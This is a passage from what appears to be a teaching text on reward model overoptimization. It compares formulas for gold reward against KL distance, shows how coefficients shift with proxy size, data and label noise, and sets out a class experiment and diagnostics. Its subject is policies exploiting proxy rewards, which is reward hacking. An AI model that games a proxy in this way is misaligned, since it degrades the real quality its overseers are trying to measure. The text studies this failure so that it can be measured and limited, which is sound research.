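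Residuals, the differences between the points and the fitted curve, can show that a formula is wrong even when R² is high. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, advises looking for a systematic pattern in them. Here the logarithmic fit is too high at n = 2 and 4, too low from 8 to 64, and too high again at 128 and 256. On real data, such a pattern only suggests that the formula is wrong, because neighbouring points have correlated errors.

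Another check is whether the fitted curve's scale constant falls within the range of the data. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) compared five formulas for an effect that grows with an error level σ. With σ between 0 and 3, an exponential plateau fitted well, but its scale constant was 8.3, far outside the data. Widening the range of σ lowered the constant to 3.95, inside the new range, and ruled out a straight line. A constant outside the range is a reason to distrust the plateau, but one inside the range does not confirm it. In the illustrative fit above, t is 1.64, well within the measured distances, even though the true curve has no plateau.

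### What would separate the two published formulas

Both published formulas contain a term proportional to d, which absorbs any change in alpha. The gap between them therefore depends only on beta and the values of n, and doubling beta doubles the gap. The student can tell the formulas apart by measuring more precisely, extending the range of n, or using a weaker proxy.

Let G be the square root of the summed squared gaps, which is 0.051 for the eight points above, and let s be the error per point. If the errors are independent, the true formula has the smaller squared error with a probability close to the chance that a standard normal draw falls below G/(2s). The table applies this to the invented proxy and to a weaker one:

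| beta (illustrative) | Largest n | Chance of picking the true formula, error 0.05 | Error needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 256 | 70% | 0.016 |
| 0.15 | 4,096 | 84% | 0.031 |
| 0.30 | 256 | 85% | 0.031 |
| 0.30 | 4,096 | 98% | 0.061 |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the setup in the first row is close to useless. If gains vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 1, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 400 prompts, 0.031 takes about 1,000 and 0.016 takes about 4,000. Doubling beta helps as much as quadrupling the number of prompts or extending n from 256 to 4,096, and it takes almost no extra work if the student does it by flipping some labels. Correlated errors change these percentages, so the table is only a guide for planning.

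The same two formulas are easier to separate in a reinforcement learning run, which covers a much wider range of d. For an exact logarithmic curve with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.175, measured at d = 1, 2, ..., 10, the best quadratic in d has a root-mean-square error of 0.088 and a maximum error of 0.16. With independent measurement errors of 0.05, the student would pick the right formula more than 99 per cent of the time. Variation between training seeds makes this harder, because it can bend a whole stretch of the curve by as much as the two formulas differ.

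In this case, however, choosing the wrong formula does little harm. The quadratic puts the peak at 43 nats, close to the true peak at 41, because the checkpoints lie on both sides of the peak. The choice of formula matters far more when the student uses it to locate a peak beyond the last measurement.

### How the original team chose its formulas

Gao and colleagues wanted a reinforcement learning formula with a finite slope at the origin, which the logarithmic form lacks. They first tried replacing log d with log(1 + d). The new formula has slope alpha at the origin and still only two coefficients, but it extrapolated substantially worse. Replacing the 1 with a fitted constant would have added a third coefficient.

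They also tried

R = d(alpha − beta·d^gamma)

which they call a power law, although unlike a·d^p it can turn down. It too needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had small values of gamma. For small gamma, (d^gamma − 1)/gamma is close to log d, so the curve is nearly the logarithmic one with a redefined alpha and beta. They kept the simpler formula.

This three-coefficient formula lets a student compare the two published ones. Setting gamma to 1 gives the best-of-n formula exactly, and letting it shrink towards 0 gives the logarithmic form. The student can fit the formula over a grid of gamma values and see which are consistent with the data. In the eight-point example, with independent errors of 0.05, gamma has a standard error of about 1.1, so the student cannot distinguish 0 from 1.

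The best-of-n formula passed a harder test. Gao and colleagues chose it with data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They could not have adjusted the formula to suit the new points, so they rightly call this a true advance prediction.

That step multiplies n by 60 but raises d only from 2.43 to 3.16, which is still enough to expose a wrong formula. Suppose someone fits the logarithmic form to the exact illustrative curve with alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.15, using powers of two up to n = 1,024. At n = 60,000 the fit predicts a gold reward of 1.23, while the true value is 1.03.

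The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. The team fitted it to the early part of each curve and compared its extrapolation with the rest, but they had chosen the formula after seeing the full curves. A formula chosen because it extrapolates well on certain runs will usually do well when tested on those same runs.

They also used their method to rule out formulas for proxy scores. Under best-of-n, proxy reward is slightly curved in d, though it looks straight, and a linear fit did not work well. When they fitted the gold-reward formulas to low-divergence proxy scores, the extrapolations were systematically too low at higher divergence, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The team reported having no satisfactory formula for proxy scores. A student who also finds no formula that fits should plot the proxy curve without a fitted line.

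### The logarithmic form with win rates

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tried the logarithmic formula on direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each comparison, such an algorithm computes how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and multiplies this by a setting that plays the part of the KL penalty. Calling the result x, the three methods they tested minimize different losses:

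- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses log(1 + exp(−x)).
- Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses (x − 1)².
- Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) uses 1 − x when x is below 1, and zero otherwise.

Rafailov and colleagues tested 63 combinations, with seven penalty settings for each method and each of three Pythia models (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They trained each for one pass over 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, and also evaluated four intermediate checkpoints. Instead of gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts to the summaries in the dataset.

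Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The 1B model showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to it, and with IPO it showed little or none. In the 6.9B runs with low penalties, win rates often peaked after only a quarter of the data.

The logarithmic formula fitted these win rates with half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d did about as well as the formula. The experiment therefore supports using d as the horizontal axis much more than it supports the logarithm. The quadratic in KL is also a weak baseline. It has the wrong shape at small distances, so it fits worse than a straight line in the illustrative table above.

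The measurements could hardly have shown whether the published form fits better than others. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/256), or about 3 percentage points. Each combination of method and model size has only seven final policies. Rafailov and colleagues lacked the compute to repeat any configuration with another seed, and they give no error bars.

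They also plotted win rates against the square root of the forward KL divergence, which averages over responses drawn from the initial policy instead of the optimized one. They fitted the same logarithmic formula to those points, and the pattern was similar. The formula can trace the hump on either axis, which suggests that it is flexible enough to follow many curves of this general shape.

These results also differ from a gold-reward curve in ways that affect the fit. A win rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it flattens near the top even if quality keeps improving. The win rate is also above zero before preference training starts, while the formula gives zero at d = 0, so a student who uses win rates should subtract the initial policy's win rate before fitting.

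### A test for a class

The fairest comparison tests how well each formula predicts points left out of its fit. Bryant and Liu (2026) provide an example for training loss in *Practical Scaling Laws*. They held out roughly the top 10 per cent of runs by compute, fitted each formula to the rest, and measured its error on the held-out runs. They repeated the fits on 200 bootstrap resamples of the training data and counted how often one formula beat another.

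They also applied a sign test to the 200 outcomes, as if each resample were a new experiment. A class should leave that step out, because running more resamples makes any given share of wins above half look more significant without adding any data.

Holding out large n is not enough for best-of-n. Because the errors are correlated, a formula that fits the noise at n = 256 will seem to predict n = 512 well. Splitting the prompts as well solves this. For a pool of 4,096 responses per prompt, the class can proceed as follows:

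1. Write down the formulas, the fitting range and the error measure before anyone sees gold scores for large n. Name one main rival to the published formula, because with five rivals one may win by luck.
2. Divide the prompts at random into halves A and B.
3. Fit every formula to the average curve of half A, from n = 2 to n = 256.
4. Predict the average gold reward of half B at n = 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096, and compute each formula's root-mean-square error.
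5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two errors for each formula.
6. Resample prompts with replacement within each half, and repeat steps 3 to 5 on each of 2,000 resamples. Each time, record the rival's error minus the published formula's error.
7. Report the average difference and its 95 per cent interval. If the interval includes zero, report a tie.

Splitting before resampling keeps copies of one prompt from appearing in both halves. An instructor can make this a true test of prediction by giving students only the curve up to n = 256 and releasing the rest after they hand in their forecasts.

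For reinforcement learning, the class should hold out a whole training run. Students fit the early checkpoints of all runs but one and predict the late checkpoints of the remaining run. They repeat this until each run has been held out once. Three seeds give only three tests, so students should report all three results instead of an interval.

Ties between formulas will be common. In the eight-point example with independent errors of 0.05, the true formula's forecast at n = 4,096 has a standard error of 0.09, and the logarithmic forecast is only 0.13 higher. Splitting the prompts makes the measurements in each half even noisier. The steps in the planning table help reduce ties, especially using a weaker proxy.

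When several formulas remain tied, a useful report gives the range of their predictions. For the illustrative proxy, the quadratic in d, the plateau, the logarithmic form and the power law predict a gold reward between 1.02 and 1.06 at n = 256, and between 1.07 and 1.24 at n = 4,096. The student can state the first range with some confidence. The second range doesn't settle whether gold reward ever falls, because two of the four formulas have no peak.

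## How the coefficients shift with reward model size and preference data

If alpha and beta change in a regular way from one proxy to the next, a student could train a few small proxies and use the formula to forecast the curve of a larger one. In the original experiment, the coefficients changed regularly with proxy size and less regularly with the amount of preference data.

### Proxy size in the original sweep

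Gao and colleagues varied the size of the proxy reward model while keeping the 90,000 training comparisons and the 1.2B policy fixed. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with size, so each tenfold increase in parameters shifted each coefficient by a roughly constant amount. Beta fell as the proxies grew, which they interpret as a steady gain in robustness. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for each size.

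For reinforcement learning, they could hold alpha constant across all sizes (in their unit of distance) and let only beta fall. That leaves one trend to fit, but the peak responds to it very unevenly. The table takes an invented alpha of 0.5 and lowers beta by 0.02 for each tenfold increase in size:

| Proxy size (illustrative) | beta | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
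| 3M | 0.20 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 30M | 0.18 | 35 | 1.07 |
| 300M | 0.16 | 70 | 1.34 |
| 3B | 0.14 | 171 | 1.83 |

The last step adds about three times as much gold reward as the first, so an error of 0.02 in a forecast of beta would matter little for a small proxy but a lot for a large one.

The trend also breaks down for the smallest proxies, and the team excluded the two near-chance ones with fewer than 3 million parameters. This is reasonable because a proxy that has learned nothing has no meaningful alpha or beta. But a student who drops points after seeing the curves can make almost any trend look smooth. Setting an exclusion rule in advance is safer, such as dropping any proxy below 55 per cent accuracy on validation comparisons.

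### What the open reproduction adds

Coste and colleagues compared proxy reward models of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters. Their bar charts show the final gold rewards, at n = 12,500 for best-of-n and at the end of training for PPO. The PPO runs differ in length, with 6,000 training steps for the 1.3B proxies and 3,000 for the others.

Nobody can recover alpha and beta from those bars. At n = 12,500 the distance is 2.90, so a final gold reward gives one equation with two unknowns:

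R = 2.90·alpha − 8.43·beta

Two curves fit an illustrative final reward of 0.6 equally well. The curve with alpha = 0.5 and beta = 0.101 peaks at about n = 1,240, while the one with alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.204 peaks at about n = 125.

The plotted best-of-n curves contain more information than the bars, and a student could read points off them and fit the published formula. Each curve averages five seeds, but the formula is linear in alpha and beta, so fitting the average curve gives the average of the five fits. The results would describe proxies trained with 25 per cent of labels flipped. All of them except the location of the peak would depend on the unit used in the plots.

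The choice of seed mattered at least as much for larger proxies. Coste and colleagues counted how often an average of five proxies selected a response with a higher gold score than a single proxy did. With flipped labels and best-of-n, the average did so 57.7 per cent of the time for 7M proxies, 57.8 per cent for 44M and 72.3 per cent for 1.3B. One possible reason, which the paper does not test, is that large proxies, trained for five passes, memorize more of the flipped labels and each make different mistakes.

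### Why three sizes barely constrain a trend

Suppose a student trains one proxy at each of those three sizes, and beta varies between otherwise identical proxies with an illustrative standard deviation of 0.04. A straight line in the logarithm of size has two coefficients, so three points leave only one degree of freedom for estimating the scatter. If that estimate equals the true 0.04, the 95 per cent interval for the slope is ±0.31 per tenfold increase in size, which is larger than beta.

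The uneven spacing of the model sizes makes this worse. The 1.3B model is about 30 times the size of the 44M model, which is only about 6 times the size of the 7M model. If the beta of the 1.3B proxy moved by 0.1, the fitted line at that size would move by 0.092, so a close fit there is little evidence that the line is right.

Training five seeds per size would shrink the interval to about ±0.024. That is enough to measure the slope but not to determine the trend's shape, because three sizes give only one check on whether it is straight. A gentle curve and a single jump between 44M and 1.3B would look much the same.

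Parameter counts also depend on which parameters the student includes. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, has a checklist that covers how a paper counted parameters and whether it excluded any, such as embedding layers. Small models have most of their parameters in the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. Without them, the three proxies have roughly 1 million, 19 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and the step from the smallest to the next is a factor of 16 instead of 6, which changes the slope of any trend.

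### Pretraining quality is mixed up with size

A proxy starts as a pretrained language model, and larger pretrained models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) trained reward models from many starting models on the same small dataset. Although only the starting model changed, performance varied considerably.

An apparent effect of reward model size can easily include the effect of a change in model family. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports accuracies of 60.5, 66.8 and 68.4 per cent on one preference dataset for ordinary reward models built on Pythia-70M, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, respectively. Going from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.2-1B multiplies the size by 14 but also switches to a newer model family, so we can't tell how much of the 6.3-point gain comes from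 size. Only the step from 1B to 3B stays within a family, and it added 1.6 points.

The obvious remedy is to use models from one family, and Pythia is suitable because its models were all trained on the same text. Even within Pythia, the smallest models may not follow the trend. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) found that they did not help predict the larger ones, while the rest gave similar fits. A student should therefore fit the trend with and without the smallest proxy.

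Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds does not reveal the errors a proxy inherits from pretraining. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward model ensembles generalized better when their members differed in pretraining seed than when they differed only in fine-tuning seed, which suggests that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model share some of their errors. Five proxies fine-tuned from Pythia-70M may therefore yield nearly the same beta even if proxies from another 70M model would yield a different one.

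### Policy size

Policy size hardly moved the peak in the original comparison of two policies. Gao and colleagues ran this comparison with a 12M proxy and got similar results with a 3B proxy. The gap between proxy and gold reward, which measures how far the policy has exploited the proxy, was also almost the same for both policies. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. They tentatively suggest that a larger policy only models the human demonstrations more accurately, without optimizing any harder against the proxy.

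Raychev and colleagues saw something different when they trained policies against a 4-billion-parameter judge that writes out its reasoning. The 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of roughly 460 steps. Each curve comes from one run and is measured in training steps rather than distance, so both findings could hold if the 8B policy moved further per step. For a class, it is sensible to use one policy throughout and treat the effect of its size as untested.

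### Preference data in the original sweep

Gao and colleagues trained proxies at every combination of size and data amount for best-of-n, but for reinforcement learning they varied the amount of data only for a 12M proxy. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimization, but alpha and beta changed less regularly with data than with size. The published plots of both coefficients against data average over all proxy sizes, so they cannot show whether the trend depends on proxy size.

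The clearest feature is a threshold at about 2,000 comparisons. With less data, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and best-of-1,000 sampling against them achieved little. With more data, all sizes improved, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to reach the threshold, though the team notes that this contradicts some of its other internal findings and may be an artefact of the setup.

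A proxy trained on more data also receives more weight updates, so the threshold might have reflected too little training instead of too little data. The team checked by passing over 2,000 comparisons four times. The last column below is a calculation from the reported losses. It gives the highest accuracy that a well-calibrated proxy could have at that loss, where guessing gives 0.693 and 50 per cent:

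| Comparisons | Passes | Validation loss | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 0.655 | 64% |

The repeated passes did not change the gold reward, while 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. A student short of data should therefore label more pairs before adding passes.

The figure of 2,000 is specific to that setup. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons from the project's own data reached 73.4 per cent accuracy on validation data from the same source. The same model trained on 90,000 comparisons from another summarization dataset reached 68.6 per cent. How the pairs are chosen also matters. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), 2,048 comparisons built around the best of 16 responses gave the same accuracy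 as 8,192 ordinary pairs. The smaller set needed twice as many generated responses, so it saved labels but not computation.

### Validation loss as a shortcut

Gao and colleagues proposed that validation loss determines robustness, so any two proxies with equal loss would give similar curves, whatever mixture of size and data produced them. They found weak evidence for this in a plot of validation loss against gold reward at n = 1,000, where most points average several seeds. If the hypothesis holds, a student could skip most of the grid.

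In other experiments, a reward model's loss or accuracy did not reliably predict how it performed under optimization. Validation loss did not predict which of Coste and colleagues' five 44M proxies would overoptimize. *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models with similar performance on familiar data can give very different rewards once a policy optimizes against them. Raychev and colleagues trained policies against seven checkpoints of one 4B judge, and the checkpoint with 79.2 per cent accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3 per cent.

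These results can all be right, because validation loss is good for rejecting failed proxies but poor for ranking the rest. The original plot covers proxies from near chance to well trained, and over that range a lower loss goes with a higher gold reward. Among proxies of similar quality, the differences in loss are small, and a loss averaged over ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how a proxy scores the few responses that best-of-n selects at large n.

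### A law for the quantity of data

Aouad and colleagues looked for the clean data trend that the original experiment lacked. Their gold reward model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 base models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A 4B Qwen3 model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The team split each prompt's responses into 300 separate pairs and labelled the resulting 300,000 comparisons with the gold reward model.

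The team trained each proxy for one pass over its comparisons. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts in a fixed order, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they recorded the highest mean gold reward over the grid of n described earlier, using pools of 8,192 responses to 128 new prompts.

This peak followed

peak gold reward = a + b·√(log M)

where a and b are fitted separately for each proxy size. Without label noise, R² was between 0.97 and 0.99 for all three sizes. For the 0.6B proxy under best-of-n it was 0.992, compared with 0.803 when √M replaced √(log M) and 0.571 for M itself. Tilting the response pool instead of using best-of-n gave nearly the same fits.

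There is strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but only weak evidence for √(log M) over log M. At 0.6B, log M fits equally well (R² = 0.990), although the team's test favoured √(log M) for the 1.7B and 4B proxies. The two forms are hard to separate because log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6 in this experiment, and a square root is almost straight over that range. When fitted to the same points, they differ by at most about 2 per cent of the total rise.

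The ten points on each line are also less independent than they look. All proxies of one size started from the same weights and saw the same comparisons in the same order at a constant learning rate, so a proxy trained on 4,800 comparisons is identical to a longer run's checkpoint at 4,800. Neighbouring points therefore share most of their training, which makes the line smoother. None of the tests measures how much the line would change with another seed.

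### Where the square root of a logarithm comes from

The theory behind the law treats optimization as picking one item from a large set. Every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate with probability p, so p describes how often a response that appears in the comparisons is relevant to a new prompt. The policy may use M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Its expected gain then cannot exceed

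σ·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Apart from constants and p, this is √(min(log M, K)). Whichever is scarcer, data or divergence, sets the limit.

The proof has one argument for each part of the minimum. The first concerns divergence. The initial policy picks responses without knowing their rewards, so the reward it gets is normally distributed around the average. A general inequality limits how far a change of policy costing K nats can raise the average of any quantity. Applied to t times the reward, for any positive t, it gives

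gain ≤ K/t + t·σ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). This is the limit on the early slope given in the first section.

The second argument concerns data and ignores the policy's budget. M comparisons include at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of them are candidates for a given prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best possible policy would know the reward of every candidate in the comparisons and choose the highest. The expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ·√(2·log m), and setting m = 2pM gives the second part of the minimum. The extra 1 inside the logarithm accounts for falling back on an average response.

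Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable dataset comes within a constant factor of the limit. They take √(2M) responses, about 775 when M is 300,000, and compare every pair. The labels then rank all the responses, so the policy can pick the best one. When the labels are noisy, they score each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins, and the same rate holds with a smaller constant.

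In the experiment, by contrast, each response appeared in only one pair, which would stop the growth entirely under the theory's assumptions. If rewards are independent, winning one comparison raises a response's expected reward by 0.56σ, so all winners have the same expected reward and more pairs add nothing. Real proxies keep improving because they learn features that carry over to new text, which the theory represents with the single number p. The theory explains why returns to data should diminish so sharply, but it does not describe how the Qwen3 proxies learned.

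Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM). The KL divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, which suggests that n can grow in proportion to M. Training the proxy on twice as many comparisons should therefore allow about twice as many samples.

### The law concerns the peak only

Peak height under the best-of-n formula is alpha²/(4·beta), so a law for the peak fixes one combination of the coefficients and leaves the other free. For example, suppose extra data raises the peak from 0.8 to 1.0 gold standard deviations, starting from alpha = 0.8 and beta = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative:

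| Change | alpha | beta | Peak height | n at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 147 |
| Only alpha changes | 0.89 | 0.20 | 1.0 | about 400 |
| Only beta changes | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.0 | about 1,400 |

The theory gives some indication of which is more likely. If the best K grows like log M, the distance d at the peak grows like √(log M), as does the height. The height equals alpha × d/2 at the peak, so alpha would have to stay constant while beta fell in proportion to 1/√(log M). The experiment did not test this deduction, because Aouad and colleagues analysed only the height.

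A class could test this prediction, but the predicted change is small. If the number of comparisons, M, increases from 2,000 to 32,000, √(log M) rises from 2.76 to 3.22, so beta would fall by 14 per cent. In the earlier worked example, a fit to a single curve determined beta only to within about 21 per cent, even with independent errors.

### Why the newer study shows no threshold at 2,000

The fitted lines of Aouad and colleagues extend down to 600 comparisons, well below the point where the original proxies began to learn. About three of the ten models on each line were trained on 2,000 comparisons or fewer. Neither paper explains the difference, so the explanation that follows is analysis rather than a reported finding.

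A threshold could be hard to see in these fits because the intercept a is free, so the line can pass through a proxy with almost no gain. If the first three of ten equally spaced models gained nothing and the rest improved linearly, a single line through all ten would still have an R² of 0.96. The R² of 0.992 for the 0.6B proxy is good evidence against such a flat start. The 0.97 for the 4B proxy is much weaker evidence, and the fits with noisy labels, at 0.95 to 0.96, do not rule it out.

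Stronger pretraining is the most plausible reason for a real difference. Parameter count alone cannot explain it, since the original threshold applied to proxies of up to 3 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models are years newer than GPT-3 and learned from far more text, so they may already represent most of the qualities that distinguish a good answer. A few hundred comparisons would then only need to teach the proxy to reward those qualities. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) supports part of this explanation. It added a stage of training on other preference data before the final comparisons, and the models then needed significantly fewer comparisons.

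The theory is compatible with that explanation. It guarantees a gain near the limit only when M reaches 8/p². That is 2,048 comparisons if p is 1/16 and 512 if p is 1/8, so a proxy that generalizes twice as well could start learning with a quarter of the data. These values of p are illustrative, and nobody has measured p for a real proxy.

With 300 comparisons per prompt, the proxy was trained on only two prompts at M = 600 and about seven at M = 2,000. Each weight update used 600 comparisons, so the proxy at M = 600 received only one update. One would expect such a narrow dataset to delay learning, which makes an early start more surprising. But the 300 pairs for each prompt share a topic, and the proxy may learn general signs of quality more easily when only the quality varies.

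The design also ties the quantity of data to the number of prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Log M always equals the logarithm of the number of prompts plus 5.7, so a fit to log M is equally a fit to the logarithm of the number of prompts. A fit to √(log M) does depend on whether M counts comparisons or prompts, because the curve has a different shape in each case.

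A student can separate the effects of prompt variety and comparison count with little compute by training one proxy on 4,000 comparisons from 4,000 prompts and another on 4,000 comparisons from 20 prompts. If the second does much worse on new prompts, variety matters more than count. Repeating both runs with an older and a newer base model of similar size would also test the pretraining explanation.

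### Label noise

Coste and colleagues flipped 25 per cent of labels in their main noisy runs and 35 per cent in a further set of runs with 44M proxies. Aouad and colleagues instead drew each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probability, which changed 33.6 per cent of the 300,000 labels. The two kinds of noise do very different damage despite their similar rates.

Uniform flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones. Suppose a feature of the text predicts the preferred response with probability 0.5 + e. After a share q of the labels is flipped, the feature appears to predict it with probability 0.5 + (1 − 2q)·e. Flipping 25 per cent of the labels halves the feature's apparent advantage over chance, and detecting an advantage half as large takes four times as many labels. The 46,000 comparisons in the template are therefore equivalent to at most about 11,500 clean ones, or at most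 about 4,100 with 35 per cent flipped. A threshold of 2,000 clean comparisons would become at least 8,000 with 25 per cent flipped.

Bradley–Terry noise falls mainly on pairs with nearly equal gold scores, where a wrong label matters least. The share of labels it flips depends on the scale of the gold scores, because the label probability uses their raw difference. If a student doubles every gold score before drawing the labels, fewer will flip. A report should therefore give the scale of the gold scores along with the share of flipped labels.

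The square-root-logarithmic trend still held with this noise, though the fits were somewhat looser. For the 0.6B proxy under best-of-n, R² fell from 0.992 to 0.951, and a fit to log M was slightly better at 0.954. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise before the trend becomes clean.

Noise also makes the proxies less alike. In the PPO runs of Coste and colleagues, five proxies trained on flipped labels disagreed much more from the start than five trained on clean ones. A student who flips labels to make the fall visible will therefore need more seeds to measure how the coefficients change. Coste and colleagues also varied the amount of data for 44M proxies. For best-of-n, they plot whole curves with flipped labels, from which a student could estimate coefficients, but they give only the final scores with clean labels.

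### A class design

Twenty-four students can measure both trends if each trains one proxy. The grid has four sizes, three amounts of data and two seeds:

| Factor | Levels |
|---|---|
| Base model | Pythia 14M, 70M, 160M, 410M |
| Parameters as a reward model | 7M, 44M, 124M, 354M |
| Clean comparisons | 3,000, 12,000, 46,000 |
| Reward model seeds | 2 per combination |

All the proxies score the same pool of responses, such as the 200 prompts with 4,096 responses budgeted earlier. The 24 proxies have about 3.2 billion parameters in total, so scoring the pool with all of them takes less than half the compute of scoring it once with a 7B gold reward model. The smaller preference datasets should be subsets of the larger ones, with one comparison per prompt, and every proxy should train for the same number of passes over its data.

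The labels should stay clean, because flipping a quarter of them would leave the smallest set worth at most 750 comparisons. With clean labels, however, gold reward may not start to fall by n = 4,096 for the strongest proxies. Their alpha and beta can still be used in the fit, but the class should report a measured peak only for curves that turn down.

Adding model sizes helps establish a trend more than adding seeds. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* recommends training additional models of different sizes, each with its own seed, instead of repeating one size. Two seeds per combination are a compromise, because the class also needs to measure how much proxies vary when only the seed changes.

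The joint fit lets both coefficients vary with size and data while all 24 curves share the same six numbers. Let x be the base-10 logarithm of the proxy's parameters divided by 100 million, and y the base-10 logarithm of its comparisons divided by 12,000. Then

R = d·(a0 + a1·x + a2·y) − d²·(b0 + b1·x + b2·y)

Here a0 and b0 are alpha and beta for a 100M proxy with 12,000 comparisons. The other four numbers are the changes in alpha and beta for a tenfold increase in size or data. The formula is linear in all six, so ordinary least squares without an intercept fits it in one step, with columns d, d·x, d·y, −d², −d²·x and −d²·y.

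Fitting alpha and beta for each proxy, then regressing the 24 alphas and the 24 betas on x and y, gives better error estimates than the joint fit. Both methods give exactly the same six numbers if every curve uses the same values of n with equal weights. The scatter around the two regressions includes the differences between training runs, which a bootstrap over prompts would miss. The regressions also treat each proxy as one observation, whereas software given every point on every curve would count hundreds.

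If beta varies between comparable proxies with a standard deviation of 0.04, as in the earlier illustration, the standard error of b1 is about 0.013 and that of b2 about 0.017. The class could detect a fall in beta of 0.04 per tenfold increase in size, which would take it from 0.22 for the smallest proxies to 0.15 for the largest, but would probably miss a fall of 0.01 per tenfold increase.

Raychev and colleagues used a similar fit for their judges, modelling the policy's rating with six coefficients for policy size, judge size and judge type, fitted to 16 combinations. For judges that answer directly, the policy's rating was about 136 points higher for each doubling of the judge's size. They warn that their grid was sparse and had no repeated seeds, though the class grid does include them.

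The class can test the assumption that the coefficients are shared. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies generally gained more from extra data, so a second fit should include the product x·y for both alpha and beta. If the two new coefficients are within their errors of zero, the simpler fit is adequate. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022) fitted a separate data exponent for each size of machine translation model and found only small differences, so one shared exponent described all the sizes reasonably well.

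To estimate the effect of training noise, the same study measured how much the loss varied between runs, added random variation of that size to the results, and refitted the law many times to see how far the exponent moved. The class can run a similar simulation before its main training runs by inventing a trend, generating 24 pairs of alpha and beta with the scatter seen in a pilot, and counting how often the fit recovers the right signs for b1 and b2.

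Finally, the class can set aside the two 354M proxies trained on 46,000 comparisons, fit the six numbers to the other 22 proxies, and write down a predicted curve before looking at the gold scores of the responses those two select. Some of those 22 have 354M parameters and others were trained on 46,000 comparisons, but none combine the two, so the prediction tests whether the effects of size and data are additive.

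## Diagnosing noisy curves and curves of a different shape

A student's gold-reward curve may keep rising, fall from the start, drop suddenly or zigzag. Each shape has several possible causes, but most of them produce different patterns in the response pool, so the student can usually find the cause without generating new text.

### Plotting gold score against proxy rank

The most useful diagnostic for best-of-n is a plot of gold score against the proxy quantile u, the 0-to-1 scale of proxy rank used earlier to derive the KL formula. The student divides u into bands and averages the gold scores in each band over all prompts. The bands should narrow towards the top, covering the lower half, the next quarter, the next eighth and so on. With 200 prompts and 4,096 responses each, the top 1/1,024 still contains 800 responses.

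Let g(u) be the mean gold score at quantile u. Weighting it by the best-of-n density from that derivation gives the mean gold score of the selected responses:

G(n) = ∫ g(u)·n·u^(n−1) du = g(1) − ∫ g′(u)·u^n du

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the second form comes from integration by parts. As n grows, u^n shrinks towards zero except near u = 1, so only the slope of g near u = 1 still matters. The functions u^n are also variation diminishing, which means that the gold-reward curve cannot change direction more often than g does. The curve therefore rises throughout if g does, and has at most one peak if g has one hump.

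*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the best-of-n curve: a steady rise, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and a steady fall. Its theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward is too broad. Suppose g, the gold reward at each quantile, is 1 between 0.5 and 0.99 and above 0.9999, and 0 elsewhere. Mean gold reward is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.92 at n = 8, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so the curve turns twice. The list of four shapes is complete only if g turns at most once. A student who sees two turns should therefore check g before attributing them to noise.

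If the curve falls and then rises, g has a valley. The proxy ranks some poor responses above average ones but still ranks the best responses highest.

### Gold reward never falls

The range of n may be too short to show the fall. If g turns down in its top bands while the gold-reward curve is still rising, the curve will fall at larger n, and the student needs more samples or a weaker proxy to see it. If g is still rising in the top band, nothing in the pool suggests a later fall.

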